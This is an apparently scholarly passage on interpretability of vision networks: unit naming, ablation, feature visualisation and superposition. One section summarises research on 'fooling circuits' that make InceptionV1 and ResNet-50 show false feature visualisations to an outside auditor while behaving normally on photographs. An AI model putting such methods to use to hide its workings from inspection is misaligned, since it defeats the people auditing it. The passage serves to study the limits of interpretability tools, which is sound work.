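In AlexNet and VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, and the second of them is the penultimate layer, which produces the feature vector. In a ResNet, each named unit in the last convolutional layer corresponds to one coordinate of the feature vector. ResNet-152 had more distinct detectors than any other network in the 2017 comparison. Bau and colleagues also rebuilt AlexNet with a last convolutional layer of 768 units, followed by average pooling and one linear layer. This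 version had many more detectors than the standard AlexNet, and its accuracy was only half a point lower.

### Units and random directions

Single units may not be the right things to name. Any weighted sum of units defines a direction in activation space, and we can find the images that score highest along it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for random directions in a classifier of handwritten digits and in AlexNet. Judging by eye, they found that the top images along a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a single unit. They suggested that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that individual units have no special role.

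Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations. A rotation replaces every unit with a weighted sum of all the units, and reversing it recovers the original values exactly. Suppose that unit 1 responds only to snow and unit 2 only to beds, so that a ski slope gives (4, 0) and a bedroom gives (0, 4). A rotation by 45 degrees produces two new coordinates:

first = (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2

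second = (unit 2 − unit 1) / √2

The ski slope becomes (2.8, −2.8) and the bedroom becomes (2.8, 2.8). The two scenes are as easy to tell apart as before, but the first coordinate now responds equally to snow and beds. If snow and beds cover the same area, that coordinate's best possible IoU with snow falls from 1 to 0.5.

Randomly rotating the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the layers above and confirmed that the rotated activations were just as useful for classification. The scene network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

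The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues probably comes from how each group measured meaning. Suppose the strongest snow response in the example is 5 and the strongest bed response is 4. The top images along the mixed coordinate will then all show snow, with beds appearing only further down the list. IoU is computed over every image, so it reveals the mixture. Zhou and colleagues give a real example of a rotated direction whose top patches consistently contained heads. Its IoU with heads over the whole dataset was still lower than a single unit's.

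The ReLU is a more likely cause of the network's preferred axes than the final linear layer. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating the features before it changes the result. Rotating the linear layer's weights, however, would cancel any rotation of the features it receives.

The rotation test shows that single units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they are the best directions to study. A carefully chosen weighted sum of units might do better still. *Network Dissection* had no way to look for one, but newer evaluation methods can evaluate one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number that depends on the input as a unit, including a weighted sum of neurons.

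### Removing a class's most important units

A unit that matches snow may not be one the network uses to recognise snowy scenes. To test this, Bau and colleagues set units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still separate one class from the other 364. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one worsened performance on training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new images.

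For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four units lowered the balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results of removing larger groups.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resort against all other classes (chance: 50%) | Choice among all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
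| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

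The researchers chose these units because switching them off reduced accuracy, so some reduction was certain. The informative results are that so few units account for a class and that the names of the top four suit a ski resort. But switching off a unit doesn't test whether its name is accurate, and the "snow" unit might respond to any large white surface.

Bau and colleagues found further evidence in adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels imperceptibly but enough to alter the network's answer. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while units for beds, heads and sofas responded more in parts of the photograph that contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or to the false one.

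### Class selectivity and importance

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether easily described units matter much. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes. The researchers then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

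Selectivity predicted that rise poorly. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers. The later layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, and of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate them most, could be misleading.

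The index measures preference for a single class, though, and a unit can detect a concept that many classes share. In a network with five animal classes and five vehicle classes, a unit that averages 4 for every animal class and 0 for every vehicle class is a perfect animal detector, but its selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features of this kind.

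Their measure of importance also averages over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and recorded the loss in accuracy for each class separately. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

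Selectivity predicted harm to the worst-affected class well: removing a more selective unit harmed that class more, even though it tended to do less harm overall. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because it also picks out chance fluctuations. But Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to random directions in the activation space, and removing those did less damage than removing units.

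The study also tested whether the visual concepts a unit matches predict what the network uses it for. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet to predict, from a unit's IoU with each Broden concept, which scene class would suffer most from the unit's removal. On units from two other copies, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units, so the concepts a unit matches do help predict its role. But simpler statistics work about as well. The same classifier was right 38.1% of the time when its input was the unit's selectivity for each class.

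Later work does not overturn either result. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter to most classes, some to a few, and some to none. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, again found that interpretable units are not critical to a network's overall performance on new images, which is compatible with large drops in accuracy on a few classes.

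Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Engineers who want to shrink a network need to know how much overall accuracy drops when a unit is switched off. Someone who suspects that a network recognises wolves by the snow needs to know how much accuracy drops on the wolf class, preferably measured separately for wolves on snow and wolves elsewhere. Selectivity is measured without switching anything off, so it can only suggest which class to examine.

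### When other units compensate

A large drop in accuracy after switching off a unit shows that the network depends on that unit, at least when nothing replaces it. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues describe how dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step, could lead to this by favoring redundant copies.

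Removing groups of units only partly solves the problem. Bau and colleagues chose the units that did the most damage when removed alone, so their groups would have left out perfect copies. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which removes the most damaging unit, tests all the remaining ones again, and repeats. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. But the greedy search would also miss a set of three perfect copies, because removing the first one would not noticeably lower accuracy.

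Copies are easier to find in the penultimate layer, because the table of contributions lists every one. The layers above VGG-16's last convolutional layer may respond as strongly to one snow unit as to three. If so, even the logit would not reveal the copies.

Training can also move the dependence to another layer. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one unit there did much less damage to its worst-affected class, but removing units from the preceding layer did more. Dropout also reduced the number of named units and lowered accuracy by 2 points. A low importance score may therefore reflect the training method more than the concept's importance to the network.

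The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common choices: zero, the unit's average over a dataset, and its value for a different image. Suppose a unit in the penultimate layer has a weight of 2 for some class, and its activation is 5.2 on the current image and 5 on average. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by 10.4, which makes the unit look essential. Setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 0.4, which better reflects how little the unit distinguishes this image from others. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, however, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

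### How accurate automatic names are

*Network Dissection* needs a fixed list of concepts with labelled image regions. Many later methods avoid this by using models trained on both images and text. CLIP-Dissect uses one such model, CLIP, to find the word or phrase that best fits a unit's responses. Others, such as MAIA and *LINE* (2026), have a language model propose names and test them against the unit.

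Researchers have usually judged such names by asking people whether each name fits the images that most activate its unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this test is too lenient. If a unit responds only to Dalmatians, the name "animal" fits all its top images, even though most animals don't activate it. They instead computed the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across ImageNet's validation images. A correlation of 1 means the activation follows the concept exactly, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

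They applied this test to ResNet-50's penultimate layer, using a model called SigLIP to judge whether each image contained the concept. The average correlation was 0.12 for names from *Network Dissection*, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.24 for Linear Explanations, the best of the methods that give each unit a single concept. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. When people judged the images for 100 of the units, the five methods in the study scored between 0.12 and 0.18.

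These low figures are only partly due to the names. A concept is either present or absent, so even an ideal name could not explain why one picture of a dog activates a dog unit more than another does. The raters also made mistakes on about 13% of judgements. But Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that most methods look only at the strongest activations and produce names too specific to fit the rest. A weighted combination of about four class labels per unit raised the correlation to 0.29. MAIA did no better than the simpler methods, but it ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

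Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test names in the opposite direction, from name to images. They generate pictures from the name, run them through the classifier, and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit in ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" passed this threshold, but only 26% of those from "small round beards" did. A method that uses only the images that activate the unit most would have kept both names.

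In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the average pass rate was 45% for names from *Network Dissection*, 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 86% for Ji and colleagues' own method, SIEVE. SIEVE's average is inflated because it excludes names with a below-average pass rate. Without that step, it was 73%. SIEVE also skips some of the hardest cases, units that don't respond clearly more to some images than to others.

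CLIP-Dissect's 58% is compatible with its correlation of 0.19, because pictures of the named concept may activate a unit strongly while many other things also activate it. The generated pictures can also be misleading, because one made from the word "snow" will often include mountains and skiers, and the unit may be responding to those.

Ji and colleagues named and ablated one ResNet-50 unit, which responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it lowered accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. The same result would be expected from a detector of cats' ears. Photographs of cats with their eyes closed could help distinguish the two.

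## Feature visualisation in InceptionV1: can pictures of a neuron be trusted?

Network Dissection can only name a unit after a concept on its list. Feature visualisation needs no list. It generates a picture that activates the unit strongly, and the viewer decides what the picture shows. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, popularised the method with pictures of every channel in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The algorithm resembles training, except that it changes the image and leaves the network's weights alone:

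1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation, usually the mean of its feature map.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat from step 2.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes step 4 as

x ← x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

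where x is the image, f(x) the unit's activation and η the step size. Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and the unit computes 2a − b followed by a ReLU. Wherever the activation is positive, the gradient is (2, −1). From the starting image (0.1, 0.1), with an activation of 0.1, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0), with an activation of 0.6. Further steps add more of the same pattern, which is the pattern of the unit's weights. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and the search may stop at a picture that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

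Optimising an image to activate a unit, without constraints, usually produces a noisy texture that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues relate these textures to adversarial attacks. They suspect that the noise comes partly from pooling and from convolutions that move several pixels at a time, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Several constraints make the picture look more natural.

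| Constraint | How it works | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Less fine noise | Suppresses real edges too |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step | Patterns that still activate the unit after small changes | Works best alongside a limit on fine noise |
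| Rescaled frequencies | Adjusts coarse and fine patterns instead of single pixels, and slows the growth of fine ones | Better pictures in fewer steps | May change which picture the search finds |
| Learned image model | Searches among images that a generative model considers realistic | The most lifelike pictures | Hides which details come from the classifier |

*Feature Visualization* makes most of its pictures with random transformations and rescaled frequencies, over 2,560 optimisation steps. *SALVE* (2025) still uses random transformations, along with a smoothness penalty.

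A constraint can also change what the viewer concludes. If a unit responds to fur, and the constraint is a generative model whose training images show fur only on animals, the picture may include a face that has no effect on the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints can introduce bias from outside the network. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the picture's statistics to those of real images. People in its two user studies found the resulting pictures easier to interpret, though some of the pictures look like paintings.

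### Photographs that activate the unit most

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and show those with the highest activations. No constraint is needed, because the images are already natural. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them. Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised picture separates the cause of the activation from things that usually appear with it, since nothing in the optimisation favours drawing a beak that doesn't raise the activation.

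A single optimised picture can mislead. For one InceptionV1 unit, the picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

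Photographs can also illustrate the whole range of a unit's activations, whereas optimisation shows only what produces the highest activations and, if run in reverse, the lowest. But a whole photograph can be uninformative if only a small part of it activates the unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found this in the early layers of transformers and showed the most active patches instead.

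### Networks altered to produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how their units respond to photographs. Their first method adds a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. It starts from two of the units that compute class scores: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. A small extra classifier, E, outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a feature visualisation at any stage of the process. Three more units combine these values:

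B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant larger than D or F ever becomes. The table uses k = 100.

| | Photograph of feathers and a doughnut | Visualisation in progress |
|---|---|---|
| F (feathers) | 8 | 2 |
| D (doughnuts) | 3 | 5 |
| E (photograph or not) | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 5 |

On photographs, A has the same activation as the feather unit and does not respond to doughnuts. During visualisation, C is zero and stays zero when the pixels change slightly, so the gradient of A comes entirely from the doughnut unit. The algorithm therefore draws a doughnut, even though A detects feathers in photographs.

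The researchers gave every class such a circuit, so that each unit displayed the picture of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time. They also made a unit display the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that stored the picture.

Their second method needs no extra classifier. It works because feature visualisation usually drives a unit far beyond the activation that any photograph produces. In one layer of ResNet-50, the researchers added a second term to each unit, with a bias so negative that the term stayed at zero for photographs. Visualisation pushed the term above zero, where it dominated the gradient. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. Its predictions also stayed the same on all 5,878 photographs in NINCO, a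 collection of objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

Both methods require someone to rebuild the network, and neither gives reason to expect such circuits after ordinary training. They matter most when a company submits its own network to an outside auditor, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the auditor should not rely on feature visualisations. However, the second method depends on a property of the ordinary ResNet-50. Even in a network that nobody has tampered with, a feature visualisation usually shows what happens at activations that photographs never reach.

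### Pictures and photographs in an unaltered InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good picture of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each class score, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which is high if the values in a layer fall in a similar order for both images.

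They then rescaled the correlations so that a visualisation scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 within a class, 0.3 between classes and 0.35 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, the score is (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

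The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. To test whether any unusual image would score badly, the researchers compared photographs from the NINCO dataset. Two NINCO photographs from the same class were still more alike than visualisations and photographs were, except in the last few layers.

They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. The experiment shows that the pictures put the network in an unusual state, but the correlation gives equal weight to every value in a layer, including those that barely affect the cat score. A picture containing only a cat's face could activate the units that matter most and still correlate poorly with photographs that also contain carpets and lawns. Weighting each value by its effect on the class score would make the test fairer. The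 experiment also covered only class scores, where the right answer is known, whereas people mostly use feature visualisation on hidden units.

A high score would not prove that a picture can be trusted either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test without showing that the unit does not respond to the cow.

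### Why a maximum is not enough

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* assumes that feature visualisation works perfectly, finding the images that give a unit its highest and lowest possible activations and reporting both values. It then examines how well someone could use this information to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

A network whose only input is one pixel, x, between 0 and 1, shows the difficulty. Unit 1 stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Unit 2 rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have their minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the same visualisation is correct for both. But at x = 0.5, unit 1 has an activation of 0 and unit 2 has an activation of 1, so any single prediction made from that visualisation is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Guessing 0.5 for every input, without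 seeing the images, is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the images don't reduce the worst-case error.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem affects neural networks in general, including trained ones. Of the kinds of function they studied, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow exact prediction every time. If someone knows that a unit's activation can change only slowly from one image to the next, a visualisation may at least show whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

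These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces units with misleading pictures. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that a trained network could easily learn functions as simple as the two above. The proof also extends to photographs, because two units can share the same top ten photographs and differ on everything else.

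### Asking people to predict activations

Experiments can measure whether the pictures help with actual units. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard task. A participant sees nine reference images that activate an InceptionV1 unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant must choose which one activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

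The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when the references were feature visualisations and in 92% when they were photographs, and they answered faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than beginners, and units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly higher scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Feature visualisations therefore contain information about a unit, but less than its top photographs do. The comparison may favour photographs because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units respond to natural images.

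Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, some of them trained on 400 million images. They chose about 84 units at random from each network and analysed 76,000 responses. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. Size, training data and accuracy made no practical difference, and people scored slightly lower on the most modern designs than on InceptionV1. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, although Cirillo and colleagues summarise the study as showing that people did better on the smaller networks. Photographs were more helpful than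 feature visualisations for all seven networks where the researchers compared the two.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activations at the strong end. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly, but this told them little about its response to images that activated it slightly less.

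### A shortcut in the task, and a redesign

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can solve this task by grouping similar pictures, without knowing what the unit responds to. If one test photograph looks like the weakly activating references, the other must be the answer.

To test this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

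The difference matters because Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, the order reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 27 points above. But this reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Informative references cut the error rate by about 57% for both networks, from 40% to 17% for ResNet-50 and from 46.4% to 20% for ViT-B/32. So the control removes ResNet-50's lead without clearly putting ViT-B/32 ahead.

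The shortcut also doesn't explain why photographs beat feature visualisations. In one version of Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they had no second group to match. They still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with feature visualisations (about 65%).

Colin and colleagues' own tasks offer no alternatives to eliminate. They also replace single units with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The aim is for each direction to represent one concept. For each direction, participants see a feature visualisation, the nine photographs that activate it most, and heat maps of where it is active in them. They then do one of two things:

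- **Pointing.** They click where they expect the direction to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100.
- **Describing.** They write a short description. CLIP rates how well it fits patches from the nine photographs (plausibility, where 0.19 is chance), and a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

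The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering the final features of six vision transformers.

| Network | What it learned from | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
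| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, a conventional classifier of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Directions that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, and networks with more such directions did better on both tasks.

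None of the study's measures of capability, such as ImageNet accuracy, correlated significantly with these scores. This is good evidence that more capable networks are not automatically easier to understand. But six networks are too few to show that the two properties are unrelated, and most of the correlations were negative. Participants also saw the feature visualisation together with photographs and heat maps, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the visualisation itself helped.

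People gave their highest confidence ratings to DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. A viewer's confidence in interpreting a picture is therefore poor evidence that the interpretation is right.

### From a picture to a claim about a unit

A feature visualisation shows that one particular pattern activates a unit strongly, which anyone can confirm by running the picture through the network. If the visualisation of unit 1 in the cat-and-dog network were a clear picture of whiskers, it would show that whisker-like patterns can activate the unit at a high level, such as 30. The unit might also respond to sofas at a lower level, which the picture wouldn't show. Lower levels matter in the penultimate layer because a sofa that activates unit 1 at 3 adds as much to the cat score as whiskers that activate it at 3.

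Checking whether the unit responds to sofas requires photographs from across its range, including sofas without cats and cats with their whiskers hidden. Ablation is needed to test whether the network's answer depends on the unit. Cirillo and colleagues therefore treat visualisation as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation. Choosing photographs is harder when a unit has no single theme. For example, one InceptionV1 unit that Olah and colleagues examined responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

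## InceptionV1's last layer: neurons that seem to mix unrelated things

Unit 55 of mixed4e, a block of layers in InceptionV1, is known as 4e:55 and responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it the best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Feature visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, so the researchers rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle property.

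Mixed4e lies two blocks before the end of the network. The last block, mixed5b, produces 1,024 feature maps, and their averages are InceptionV1's feature vector. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the researchers found almost no units there that were easy to interpret. This makes a table of contributions ambiguous. If the unit that contributes most to "tabby cat" also responds to car fronts, its contribution doesn't show whether the network detected whiskers or a radiator grille.

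*Zoom In* also traced a circuit, meaning a group of units and the weights that connect them. One unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field (the part of the image that affects it) and car windows at the top. The next block has no dedicated car unit, and the car signal spreads over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had a clean car unit before mixing its signal with others, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was no accident. They named it superposition and suggested that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish which is present.

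### Storing three features in two units

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a network must store three features (cat, dog and car) but has only two units. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

car = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a picture by adding up the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the products and applying a ReLU. Multiplying and adding two features' directions in the same way gives their interference, the amount one feature adds to the reading of the other. For cat and dog it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and it is the same for the other two pairs.

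| Picture contains | Stored vector | Readings for cat, dog, car | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, dog and car | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is perfect. With two, each reading falls to half its true value, and with all three the information disappears. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most pictures. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of pictures, 99% of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share falls to 43%.

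*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks trained on artificial data store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active. Larger layers have more room for this because random directions in them overlap less. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.03, so a layer of that size could hold far more than 1,024 features if few of them were active at once.

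InceptionV1's activations come after a ReLU and can't be negative, so they would need a different arrangement, such as (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, 1) for car. Unit 1 then responds to cats and cars, and unit 2 to dogs and cars. A later unit can detect a car by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which is 1 for a car and 0 for a cat or a dog alone. But a photograph of a cat with a dog also gives (1, 1), so the later unit would respond as if the photograph showed a car.

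Polysemantic units are an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for them, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. When the earlier example rotated a snow unit and a bed unit by 45 degrees, each new coordinate responded to both, although two units were enough for two features. A unit may also compute something that its observer doesn't recognise. To multiply x by y, a network can use

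xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and learn units for x + y and x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would find that the first unit responds to both, and might call it polysemantic. The cause matters for the remedy. A rotation separates snow from beds exactly, but no rotation can give each of three features a unit of its own when there are only two units.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy for superposition is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that supplied the directions in Colin and colleagues' tests. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer and leave the original network unchanged. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses a standard version. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of codes, one for each learned feature k:

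z_k = max(0, w_k · (x − b) + β_k)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the codes:

x̂ = b + Σ_k z_k d_k

Here w_k is a list of weights, β_k is a bias, b is an offset that all features share, and d_k is the feature's direction, which has length 1. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = (mean squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × Σ_k z_k

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most of them to zero. Li sets λ to 0.001 and learns 6,144 features for a layer whose vectors have 768 numbers.

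The cat, dog and car directions show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals both 1 × cat and 2 × cat + 1 × dog + 1 × car. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the codes add up to 1 in the first version and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the version with only a cat.

In an early success, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

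However, the loss measures only how well a short list of codes rebuilds the activations, not how later layers use them, so the network may not use every learned feature. Suppose whiskers and pointed ears have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every cat photograph in the collection shows both at strength 1. Separate features would need two codes of 1, which total 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a code of 1.41. The merged feature therefore has a lower penalty, even if the classifier's weights use only the whisker direction.

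A feature can also describe the activations accurately without affecting the answer. In the toy cat-and-dog network, moving a cat outdoors changed the feature vector from (3, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0). An autoencoder could learn (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1, as an "outdoors" feature. Subtracting that feature's contribution from the outdoor vector would leave the cat probability at 83%.

### Tests of learned features in vision models

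Several studies from 2026 tested autoencoder features in vision transformers, which keep a separate vector for each small patch of the image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) measured how well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active. A captioning model described every patch of each image. For each feature, a language model was given the captions and activations for five of the ten images that activated it most, and described what they had in common. A language model then used this description to predict the feature's activation on every patch of the other five top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

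A user study supported the description score as a measure of interpretability. The standard measures of an autoencoder, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Sparse codes and accurate reconstruction are therefore poor evidence that people can understand the features. However, the language models receive only captions, so the score misses any texture that the captions omit. Half of the test images also come from the top of the feature's activation range, so the score may miss a second meaning that appears at moderate activations.

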